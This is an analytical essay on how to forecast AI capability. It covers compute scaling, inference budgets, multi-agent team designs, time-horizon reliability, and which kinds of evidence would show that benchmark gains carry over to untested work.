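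The recipe has to stay fixed because changing it can greatly affect performance. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi discusses OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in how well they predicted text after pre-training. Meanwhile, the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 5.9 hours. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units and had little unseen text to test them on. Still, a forecaster who attributed the longer time horizon to pre-training would probably have been badly wrong.

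Compute for later training, such as reinforcement learning, may also have grown at a rate that can't last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and that growth will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If a developer's total compute quadruples every year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 25% over two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 400-fold, or 20-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that compute can grow only fourfold a year.

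Progress can also speed up without faster growth in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation by METR at Anthropic, where the company's internal version of ECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

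If METR is right, a relationship between compute and capability fitted to older Anthropic models would underestimate newer ones. Outsiders can't check whether METR is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The index measures general capability, so agentic performance could have accelerated more or less than the index did.

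### Inference compute

Testing how inference compute affects capability is much cheaper than testing the effect of training compute, because it requires only one trained model. Researchers can let the model work longer on each attempt, give it more attempts, or run several copies together, and these methods can have quite different effects.

The GPT-5 example shows the limits of repeated attempts. If the model has six attempts at each task and a perfect checker picks out any success, its score rises from 50% to about 66%. More attempts can't raise it above 67% if the model can't solve the third of tasks it always failed. Longer attempts might still solve some of those tasks, so researchers need to vary the length and number of attempts separately.

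A ranking of models can also depend on the budget. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found that on most of OpenAI's charts for its GPT-6.2 models, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar maximum scores, but OpenAI's reached any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose which charts to publish, so they may favour its models. On Artificial Analysis's index, Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum effort setting, but at a lower setting it scored 62, level with its rivals. Comparing whole curves of success against cost avoids picking a budget that favours one model.

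### Varying the model and the agent design

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six agentic benchmarks, using the same tools and prompts. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest team, agents worked separately and the system combined their answers. In the others, the agents debated, worked under a coordinator, or did both. This gave 260 combinations of model, agent setup and benchmark.

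| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team (%) | Worst team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 57 | 35 | 17 |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the agents could divide the work, with one reading company filings and another the news. In PlanCraft each step depends on the one before, so dividing the work only added messages. Working in a team made almost no difference on average (-0.3%) across all the benchmarks and team designs.

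The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are imprecise because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, which gives its score a margin of error of about 20 points. The effects on Finance Agent and PlanCraft are far larger and are based on 50 to 100 tasks per combination. They show that a claim about how agents scale has to specify the agent's design as well as the model.

It's less clear how closely the study controlled inference compute. Kim and colleagues describe the token budgets as matched, but they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 13.6 for the most complex teams. The two had almost the same success rate, so by that measure the teams must have used about five times as many tokens. If so, the average result is evidence that using extra inference compute for coordination often brings no improvement.

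The study also tested general capability as a predictor of success, using an index of reasoning, coding and knowledge on which the models scored from 42 to 71. Each increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a 12.6-point increase in success rate, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 21.8. However, this interval assumes that all 260 results are independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

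They also averaged each model's single-agent scores over the benchmarks, and this average correlated with the general index at only 0.45. They take this to confirm that general indices diverge from agentic performance. With nine models, though, the 95% interval runs from about -0.31 to 0.86, so the relationship between general capability and agentic performance could be very weak or strong.

A simple equation with the model's index, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variance in held-out scores. Adding 16 more terms, mostly about coordination, raised this only to 37.3%. The full equation was better at choosing a design, picking the best one for 87% of held-out combinations. But it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting altogether, a test that is closer to forecasting performance on untested work.

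### Evidence that would carry over to untested work

Even a clear result for every input would apply only to the kinds of tasks tested. Extending it to other work requires evidence against the competing explanations of rising scores. The table ranks five kinds of evidence, starting with the one that would rule out the most explanations.

| Evidence | What it would rule out | What could still explain the result |
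|---|---|---|
| 1. Success on new private tasks unlike the training data | Leaked questions and training for that type of task | Skills that happen to overlap with trained ones |
| 2. Completed paid work | Loopholes in scoring and a bias towards tasks that are easy to check | Training for that kind of work |
| 3. Correlations within one release window | A trend over time that raises all scores | Some developers training harder for every test |
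| 4. Forecasts registered before release | Choosing a method after seeing the results | Any steady trend, whatever its cause |
| 5. Success at high reliability | Occasional lucky successes | Leaks, targeted training or a trend over time |

The first evidence to look for is improvement on new private tasks that no developer has prepared models for. Separate training for each skill, the main alternative to a general ability, couldn't explain such improvement. METR keeps some of its tasks private, but most belong to fields that developers train for heavily. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because answers are easy to check. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, which provides no external tools and hasn't been a focus of that training. This suggests that the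 gains are partly specific to what models are trained on, although there is only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

A private test can leak once developers have run their models on it. Researchers who want to measure a trend could write 300 tasks at once, divide them at random into three sets, and use a new set each year.

The best test of paid work would take a random sample of jobs that clients already pay for and let the clients accept or reject the results without knowing who did them. Existing trials are much less systematic. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. These trials involve suppliers, staff and government paperwork, which benchmarks mostly leave out, but a few businesses can't show how success changes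 with capability.

The amount of work AI produces is a weaker measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures show heavy use, but an engineer can merge a lot of code that adds little or needs repair later.

Estimating a correlation within a release window takes more models than leading developers release in a few months. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They could combine several windows by calculating the correlation within each one and averaging the results. Individual cases, such as the short time horizon that tdko reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

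Registered forecasts can turn out too low or too high. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast about tasks that models solve without writing out their reasoning. The median prediction was that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. This shows how quickly a fitted trend can break, though the measure isn't agentic. A forecast would be more informative about general capability if it used general scores to predict which of two models released in the same month would do better on a new agentic task, because a trend over time can't predict that.

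High reliability matters for long work because a user may not notice a failure until much later. Metavert reports that METR estimated the time horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success (5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours for 80%. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would imply 3.9 hours at 80%. The lower estimate of 1.5 hours suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length, although the 12-hour estimate is uncertain enough that a constant error rate could still explain both results.

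METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't report a 99% time horizon. A logistic curve through the 50% and 80% estimates would put it at about 44 seconds, but that is a long extrapolation and would be difficult to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is at least 99% would take about 300 tasks, even if the model never failed. If 2% of those tasks were faulty and impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length.
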